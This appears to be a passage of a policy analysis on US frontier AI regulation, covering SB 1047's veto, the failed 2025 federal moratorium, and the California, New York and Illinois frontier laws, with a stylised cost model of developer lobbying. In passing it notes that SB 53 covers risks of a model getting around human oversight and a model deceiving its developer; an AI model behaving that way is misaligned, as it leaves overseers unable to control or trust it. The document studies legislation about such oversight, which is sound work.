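The bill's supporters agreed with OpenAI that federal law would be better in principle. Computerworld's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill as lawmakers prepare to vote* quoted Wiener as saying that "ideally, Congress would handle this", but he said Congress had not done so and probably wouldn't. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law. He also dismissed the warning that companies would leave the state, since the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was headquartered.

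Anthropic, also a developer, reached a similar view of Congress. It had first offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It objected mainly that a new state division would issue detailed guidance and that the state could enforce it before any harm had occurred. The legislature removed the division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, although the attorney general could still seek a court order to prevent harm. On August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

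Anthropic accepted that national security risks might in theory be the federal government's responsibility. But it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It also thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. The burden of a state law therefore varied between developers, or at least their public estimates of it did. A company that already had a safety protocol and was willing to have a court examine it had less to fear from SB 1047.

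### Did anyone follow up with a federal bill?

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for federal oversight of frontier models, covering the same biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers as SB 1047. Romney introduced a similar bill in December, but it died when the session ended shortly afterward. In its August letter, OpenAI praised other federal efforts but did not mention the framework, which was much closer to SB 1047 than any of the three bills OpenAI named.

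OpenAI, Google and Meta are not known to have drafted or endorsed a binding federal frontier bill in the months after the veto. This is only moderate evidence about what they wanted, because companies often comment on drafts in private and Congress had little time left that year. Still, a company that wanted federal duties could easily have shown it in August by naming one it would accept.

The federal activity that opponents cited was also limited. KQED reported that the House Science Committee had recently advanced nine bills, all with uncertain prospects, and that no bill with the scope of SB 1047 had left any committee. Lofgren said after the veto that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". As a member of the minority party, she could not have brought a bill to the floor herself.

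Some advocates tried to hold the bill's opponents to their word. On October 3, Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported new calls for federal regulation. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and other members of Congress who had requested the veto to pass national safeguards. The group wanted them to start with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, such as whistleblower protection. In July 2025, Congress was still only discussing a whistleblower bill for AI workers.

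The leverage theory applies only if industry fails to stop the state law, and industry stopped SB 1047. The episode therefore doesn't show that developers would have rejected a binding federal law if California had enacted the bill. OpenAI committed itself to very little by asking for federal rules while the governor could still veto the bill. After the veto, the company no longer needed to offer Congress anything in return for relief from it.

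### The veto, and bills that asked for less

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He did not base the veto on the argument that regulation belonged in Washington. He rejected the claim that the state had no role in national security risks from AI and agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe.

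He objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he argued, it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems could do.

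These objections conflict, as Senator Scott Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Concern about small models supports covering more developers, while concern about basic functions supports requiring less of them. Judging risk by where a model is used also works badly for the harms in the bill, because someone seeking help with a pathogen could ask a general-purpose chatbot. Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that a governor who couldn't judge the technical claims might have considered a veto the safer choice. Many in the industry were telling Newsom that the bill would do damage.

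Newsom also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy. It appeared in June 2025 and, according to CSIS, emphasized transparency and suggested outside evaluations and whistleblower protection. State legislators were also moving toward transparency. That summer, the leading frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan all required developers to publish safety protocols, and Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the change partly to the fight over SB 1047. The new bills dropped SB 1047's liability for developers, its shutdown requirement and its duties on computing providers. Michigan's bill kept outside audits, while California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 but removed it before passing the bill.

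This made state laws easier to enact and less worrying to the companies they covered, which already published much of what the new bills required. In the earlier inequality, C_s fell, so a developer would no longer accept as strict a federal floor to escape state law.

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that if the law required only transparency, a company could publish very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or rules on insurance. Most of the 2025 bills had no such incentives. New York's came closest by banning "unreasonable" risks, and in July 2025 Governor Hochul still had until the end of the year to negotiate changes to the bill.

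## January to July 2025: the attempt to ban state AI laws for ten years

In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that the federal government was already acting. President Trump rescinded that order soon after he took office in January 2025. The next month, his Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in a new AI Action Plan, which gave companies that had said frontier rules should be federal a chance to propose them.

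### What companies asked the White House for

On March 13, OpenAI (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. In return, they would get a single point of contact in government, classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability. That protection would include preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

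The proposal contained no binding duty. OpenAI called participation "purely voluntary and optional" and set no minimum for what a participant had to test, publish or fix. OpenAI's general principles included following technical standards and being "held accountable" for breaking them, but none of the framework's six proposed functions would have held a company to account.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. OpenAI was asking for relief from state law in exchange for something it had already agreed to do. This makes C_f, the federal burden in the earlier inequality, almost zero.

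Google made a vaguer request the same day. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models" and to create a national framework focused on security. Such a framework could include binding duties, but Google didn't propose any for frontier developers. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Google also argued developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

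Andreessen Horowitz went further and opposed regulating model development at any level of government. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said in February that regulators should stay far away from model development, according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). In March, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault wrote in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (2025) that the federal government must lead in regulating the market for AI models, while states police harmful conduct within their borders. They also told policymakers to "regulate harms, not AI model development". If Congress followed both pieces of advice, states would lose their frontier laws and no similar federal law would replace them.

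Some companies that wanted preemption had little reason to worry about laws on frontier AI. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists Uber and JPMorgan Chase among those that asked for it. Meta, which does train large models, complained that fragmented state rules would raise its costs.

Anthropic (2025) came closest to requesting a duty on developers. It wrote on March 6 that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. Before any such requirement, it wanted the government to build up its own ability to test models and to keep the AI Safety Institute. PYMNTS's list of Anthropic's main requests does not include state laws.

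The companies wrote these comments for an administration whose vice president, JD Vance, had said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer found the word "safety" once each in the OpenAI and Google comments and nowhere in Meta's, while Anthropic used it only when naming the AI Safety Institute. A company might have been willing to accept more regulation than it mentioned in its comments.

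### The House text

On May 13, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a Republican provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. This went much further than OpenAI's request, which was for relief from rules on frontier model security for companies that cooperated with the government. The House provision covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" in every sector, and it did not require any cooperation from developers.

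Before the floor vote, Republicans narrowed the wording slightly. The revised text, which *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces, barred states and localities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" systems that had entered interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. Republicans also added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the whole budget bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

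The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, doubted that states would bother to pass AI laws they couldn't enforce. Her list of threatened laws included:

- Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination;
- Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with an AI;
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation;
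- a Montana law that lets candidates sue over election deepfakes;
- the right, in 17 states, to opt out of automated profiling.

The exception for criminal laws would have let states prosecute people who spread sexual deepfakes, but victims could have lost their right to sue.

No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law. The moratorium would have prevented California or New York from enforcing one later, but the laws it would have suspended immediately covered other subjects, and Republican states had passed many of them.

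Supporters said a pause would end the patchwork of state laws and give Congress time to write its own AI law (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). Sen. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states", but he was unsure the ban could get through Senate procedure. On the leverage theory, a ten-year pause would make a federal law less likely, because companies free of state AI laws for a decade would have little reason to help Congress pass one.

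### The Senate version and the broadband money

Sen. Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released the Senate version on June 5. To satisfy the budget rule in reconciliation, he tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described the text as adding $500 million for AI infrastructure and requiring states to pause their AI rules to be eligible. Center for American Progress read the same text as a ban that would bind every state, whether or not it took the new money. Cruz had also dropped the exception for criminal laws, which put at risk statutes such as Utah's law extending its definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

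Cruz revised the text after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns. By June 23, the moratorium had become a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025). Two days later, he described it as voluntary and said it did not target existing broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called his dispute with Cantwell "a $40 billion disagreement".

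Cruz said the conditions applied only to the optional $500 million. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that they could also apply to the rest of the BEAD money. The federal agency in charge of BEAD had already committed that money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to internet providers. Under the revised text, she argued, a state could not do so until it certified that it would stop enforcing its AI laws. The agency could also withdraw a state's existing grant and reissue it with the new conditions. On her reading, Utah could lose access to $317 million even if it never asked for any of the new money.

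Axios reported that Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation also thought the administration could use the text to rescind existing grants. The Center for American Progress thought a later revision fixed nearly all of these problems, but it still worried about one phrase on funding.

The Senate version would have helped frontier developers more if it put the whole program's funding at stake, because few states could easily have refused the pause. If only the $500 million was at stake, the average share would have been $10 million a state, and California could have given that up to keep a frontier law. Companies might then have escaped the laws of states that wanted the money, but California, the most important state, could still have regulated them.

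### The five-year compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the leading Republican critics of the ban, announced a deal with Cruz on June 29. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that Republicans looked closer to keeping a modified version. Under the deal, the pause would last five years and apply to states that sought part of the $500 million. Cruz said the agreement also protected children and creative artists.

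Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She said there were "problems with the language" and that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On Monday evening, she joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins of Maine and Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

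The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. The Daily Caller News Foundation identified Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, as the only senator who voted to keep it. Cruz therefore voted to remove his own provision. He said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that he blamed "outside interests". Trump signed the budget bill on July 4, without the moratorium.

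### Supporters and opponents

Large technology companies and their trade groups lobbied for the moratorium, according to the Center for American Progress, which opposed it. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade group for internet and network companies, praised Cruz for linking broadband expansion to "a national AI framework". The text would have limited state frameworks without creating a national one.

The companies' Action Plan comments are weaker evidence that they supported this ban. OpenAI and Google had asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier AI, but neither had requested a ten-year halt to state laws on deepfakes or rent-setting. In its comment, Andreessen Horowitz left states a role in policing harmful conduct, which the moratorium would have restricted.

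Anthropic opposed the ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly. He warned that the country could end up with neither state rules nor a national policy. He wanted a federal transparency standard requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce serious risks. He accepted that such a standard could replace state laws.

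This was close to the trade the leverage theory predicts, but it would have required little change from Anthropic, which already published a policy of this kind. After the White House released its Action Plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called transparency standards for AI development one of the "crucial next steps".

Most of the opposition came from people with other concerns. The Senate Commerce Committee release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, issued by Cantwell's side, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Gov. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors". Parents whose children had died after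 online harms asked senators to remove the provision. Tennessee's attorney general joined Blackburn and Cantwell at a June event to warn about the effect on consumers.

Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported two main objections among Republican senators: some thought their own states had useful AI laws, and others disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Neither objection depended on a view about catastrophic risk. Frontier safety advocates were part of a coalition that could defeat the ban, but most of the coalition had not asked for federal duties on frontier developers.

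### What industry wanted first

Much of the industry preferred relief from state laws without binding federal duties. OpenAI proposed this in writing, Andreessen Horowitz argued on principle against duties on model development, and large companies lobbied for a moratorium that included no federal duties. OpenAI's proposal also makes it harder to believe that its 2024 call for federal rules was an offer to accept binding duties.

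Developers who preferred bare preemption might still have accepted less, though. In the spring of 2025, they could hope to get it through reconciliation, which needed no Democratic votes, and no state had yet enacted a frontier law. In the inequality, p looked fairly high and C_s was still mostly a forecast, so developers had little to lose by holding out. Under the moratorium texts, they also never had to choose between a federal safety floor and continued state regulation, so we can't tell from this episode which they would have chosen. Anthropic's position also shows that the industry did not have a single preference.

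### How many votes bare preemption had

Opposition to a moratorium was much weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz still wanted a moratorium when he voted to strike this one, and other Republicans may have seen no point in defending a provision its sponsor had given up on. Even the Center for American Progress, which had good reason to present the vote as a rejection of preemption, attributed the defeat to bad drafting and the difficulty of fitting the ban into a budget bill.

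The negotiations before the vote are better evidence. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican defections were enough to remove it, and Blackburn and Collins were two. Although Cruz needed only a simple majority, he had to halve the pause and offer exceptions to win over one critic. If he was right that the compromise would have passed, the Senate was close to approving a limited form of bare preemption in late June 2025. But he had an obvious interest in making that claim, and no vote tested it.

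Outside reconciliation, Cruz would also have needed at least seven Democratic votes, and nothing in the episode suggests he had them. Blackburn opposed the moratorium because she wanted protections for children and for people's privacy, and governors opposed it because they wanted to keep their powers and their broadband funding. Voting against the moratorium therefore did not imply support for a minimum federal safety standard.

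State legislators kept working on frontier AI laws despite the threat of a moratorium. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, while the Senate was still negotiating. In the week after the Senate bill became law, Wiener proposed amending SB 53 to add transparency requirements for developers, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer.

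## September 2025 to September 2026: California, New York and Illinois enact frontier laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. California became the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. New York's governor signed a second frontier law that December, and Illinois's governor signed a third in July 2026. By then the three laws shared most of their wording, and a developer could meet most of the duties in all three states with one set of documents. The leverage theory works only if state laws are burdensome enough that companies would make concessions to escape them, and it isn't obvious that these laws were.

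In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. He defended California's role in shaping AI policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

### SB 53 and how little it can compel

A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and a "very light-touch approach". The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places most of its requirements on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish, follow and annually review a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

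Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The summaries are confidential and can cover models that the public has never seen. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has fewer duties. It must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

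SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer discovered that foreign spies had copied its best model, it would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

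Under SB 53's penalty clause, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can comply with the law even if its framework is as thin as the one Bullock described. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Suppose one company's framework says only that it will consider expert advice before releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, while a second company promises to hold back any model that scores above a stated level on a named test. The second company can be fined for releasing a model that scores above that level, but the first can hardly break its promise. The law therefore creates more legal risk for the company that commits itself to more.

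The statute sets no minimum level of detail and gives no agency the power to set one, though a court might decide that one vague sentence doesn't "describe" how a company approaches a topic. A company can also weaken its commitments if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's penalties for harmful violations rose with the cost of training and could have been many times higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that SB 53 does not clearly cap penalties for a continuing violation, so the total could exceed $1 million.

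SB 53 still gives California some power over xAI. The company can't lie about its safety practices, and it can't stop its risk staff from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general. But the law doesn't let the state order the company to test more thoroughly or delay a release.

### New York replaces its own text

The RAISE Act was stronger when the New York legislature passed it in June 2025 than when Governor Hochul signed it. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier print, published by the New York State Senate, went further, requiring annual outside audits and setting penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also treated the theft of model weights as a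 reportable incident if the theft gave evidence of increased risk, even if no one had been injured. CSIS found that the audit requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her memorandum she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an account of the amendments by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She said publicly that the act built on California's law and created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", while the federal government lagged behind. She presented similarity to California as an achievement in itself, and as a substitute for federal action more than a way to provoke it.

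Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one that copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. The new article drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training but sells very little would now avoid the heavier duties, unless it belonged to a larger corporate group.

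The release ban was the biggest loss for the leverage theory, because the ban could have kept a company from selling a product in New York that it could sell elsewhere.

New York kept some duties that California doesn't have. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. Large developers fund the office and must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten topics, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. That wording and the power to make rules give New York a better chance than California of forcing a company like xAI to write a more substantial framework. How much better depends on the new office's rules, which won't apply until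 the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. He said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many of them were captive to special interests, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. State Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, said Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

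The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual independent audit for large developers from January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) observes that neither of the earlier laws has anything comparable. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

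The audit mainly checks compliance. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially met the section's requirements, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer that promises little in its framework could therefore pass. The audit would do more to restrain a company that makes detailed promises, because an outsider would see the internal records that show whether it kept them. Under the other two laws, the state mostly has to rely on the company's own account or on a whistleblower.

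Illinois also doesn't license the auditors. California took up auditor oversight in September 2026 with two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. When Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, it would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 originally would have had AI auditors enroll with the state and follow rules on their conduct. As introduced, neither bill would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor or certifier. Virginia enacted a bill in 2026 to study independent verification, though earlier versions would have created a licensing system, the Future of Privacy Forum reports.

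### The three laws side by side

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
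| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Framework (large developers) | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | Same | Same; large developers' risk summaries must be machine-readable |
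| Summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
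| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing (large developers) | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a rulemaking office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state emergency management agency |
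| Federal substitute | For incident reporting | For incident reporting, with copies to New York | For the act as a whole, if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits |

Lawyers disagreed about whether the three laws amount to one standard or three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the same core template in all three states and an emerging common model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote in the same month that Illinois was adding to "an emerging patchwork". Lawyers had split the same way over New York's law in the spring. Morrison Foerster thought the amendments might ease compliance across several states, while a client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called the law another unique state standard and its 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's.

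The table mostly supports the first reading. The differences between the laws add work, but the requirements don't conflict. A developer that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. A framework detailed enough for New York will satisfy the other two. The Illinois audit is an extra expense, but no other state forbids it. The second reading fits the paperwork better, since each state has its own office, forms and fees, and New York's new office could write rules that make its law differ more from the others. But this burden is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and gives it little reason to ask Congress for a new regulator.

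California and Illinois also limited local regulation so that developers would not face different rules within the state. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly went further and made regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

### Clauses written for a federal law

All three legislatures planned for possible federal action. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standard is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it counts as meeting the state's reporting duty to the extent that it follows that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates California law.

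The clause includes guidance documents, which are usually not binding. If a federal agency published voluntary advice on incident reporting and California designated it, the state could fine a company that chose this route and then ignored the advice. A developer could therefore get a single reporting system without any action by Congress. But the route doesn't cover the framework or the transparency reports, and the office may decline to designate anything.

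New York copied the arrangement but also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it, so the state still gets the information even though it gives up its own reporting standard.

Illinois offers more relief on stricter terms. A developer that follows a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and the state agency must designate rules that qualify. To qualify, a federal rule must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. A federal law that copied SB 53 would not qualify, because SB 53 does not require an audit. In effect, Illinois has set terms for letting a federal law replace its own, and they resemble the bargain in the leverage theory. But Congress could preempt the Illinois law without meeting them.

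SB 53's closing provisions state that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, but the Supremacy Clause already has this effect. The act's clause on definitions is more useful. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the thresholds, it must align with a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow.

These provisions would make floor preemption cheaper for developers, because a company that met a qualifying federal rule would spend less complying with the surviving state laws. They also reduce the harm to a company if Congress does nothing, because a suitable federal guidance document could be enough to end duplicate incident reporting.

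### The developers' positions

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. Shen and Lim write in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that AI companies are divided over the law, and that Anthropic was an early proponent but would still prefer a consistent federal approach. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that Congress was the better place for these rules, but that it didn't want to wait for agreement in Washington while AI advanced.

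OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In an open letter in August 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 gave OpenAI much less. It lets developers comply through a federal standard only for incident reporting, and only if that standard is equivalent. OpenAI still welcomed the law after the signing as a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Later, a separate frontier bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted either a commitment to the European requirements or an agreement with a federal agency, as Lehane had proposed, but the Illinois bill that became law accepted neither.

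When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, both companies expressed support and called for federal legislation. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, told The New York Times that transparency laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them. The Daily Herald reported that both companies then supported the Illinois bill while it was in the legislature, although it required audits and the other two laws did not.

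The other large developers said less. Meta, which had warned that SB 1047 would make California unfavorable to AI, called SB 53 a positive step. Google and xAI are not known to have endorsed any of the three laws.

OpenAI said explicitly that it was using state laws to reach a national standard, the aim of Lehane's "reverse federalism". Heck's statement also treats state laws as a foundation for Congress, but its phrase "build on" suggests a federal law that does more than the state laws. The two strategies led to support for the same bill in Illinois, even though one calls for states to match each other and the other for each state to exceed the last.

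This support does not fit well with the leverage theory, which predicts that industry will fight the state laws and lose. OpenAI fought SB 1047 but supported SB 315 in 2026. A company might support a law because it expects to lose anyway and wants to influence the text, which is roughly how Lehane explained OpenAI's approach to states like California. It might also want its competitors to bear costs that it already bears. Either way, the two developers evidently thought they could tolerate these laws, which suggests that C_s, the cost of state law in the inequality, is low. The legislative findings in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also suggest this, since both state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice.

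### A better template and less pressure

Matching state laws make it easier for Congress to write a frontier statute. Its staff can copy definitions that three legislatures have accepted and two leading developers have supported, and members can point to a bill that passed the Illinois House with no votes against it. The drafters of the U.S. House bills in the summer of 2026 reused much of SB 53's wording. But the text has had little testing, because only California's law was in force in 2026 and its first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027.

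This similarity also lowers C_s, as in the earlier example where one framework could satisfy three state laws. A developer then pays only for the most expensive version of each duty, plus some filing costs.

A made-up example illustrates how this affects the choice between a weak federal law and a strong one. Suppose the framework and model reports cost a developer 10, incident reporting costs 2, and the Illinois audit costs 5. Starting again in each state would cost 3 × 10 + 3 × 2 + 5 = 41. If one set of documents and one reporting system serve all three states, the total is 10 + 2 + 5 = 17.

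Suppose Congress offers to replace the state laws with one of two federal statutes. The first copies SB 53 and costs the developer 12. The second adds licensed reviewers who judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, and costs 25. As before, fighting on costs 5, and p is the chance that industry wins bare preemption.

- With separate state duties, refusing costs the developer up to 46. It accepts even the stronger statute if p is below about 0.51.
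- With shared duties, refusing costs at most 22. The developer rejects the stronger statute whatever it thinks of p, but accepts the copy of SB 53 if p is below about 0.59.

Convergence therefore leaves a federal law possible but makes a weak one more likely than a strong one, because companies will accept a federal statute that closely resembles what the states already require and have little reason to accept much more. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect holds as long as one set of documents satisfies several states' requirements.

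Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York account for about 20 percent of the country's population and 40 percent of its AI market. They concluded that the three laws create a national standard in practice, according to the Daily Herald. Their combined share may not matter much, because a safety framework covers a company's models rather than its customers in one state, so California's law alone could have nearly the same effect. If the lawmakers are right, developers already have most of the uniformity they would otherwise seek from Congress, at least on catastrophic risk.

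Fear of future laws could restore some of the pressure, since C_s includes laws that states haven't passed yet. Each law in this series was somewhat stricter than the one before. New York shortened California's reporting deadline and Illinois added audits, so a developer might reasonably worry that a fourth or fifth state would go further. But the strongest provisions repeatedly failed to become law. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, New York dropped both audits and the release ban, and Utah's HB 286 died after the White House opposed it. Michigan's bill does require audits, but CSIS judged in 2026 that it was not close to final approval and could lose that requirement, as SB 53 had. Based on this record, a company would expect more disclosure laws like SB 53, and perhaps more audits, but not another SB 1047.

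The start dates weakened the pressure further. While the House debated frontier bills in the summer of 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three laws already binding developers. New York's duties were six months away, and the Illinois audit, the most demanding duty in any of the laws, was about eighteen months away. Companies that disliked the audit had plenty of time to ask Congress to override it before they had to hire an auditor.

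## November 2025 to July 2026: the White House campaign against state AI laws

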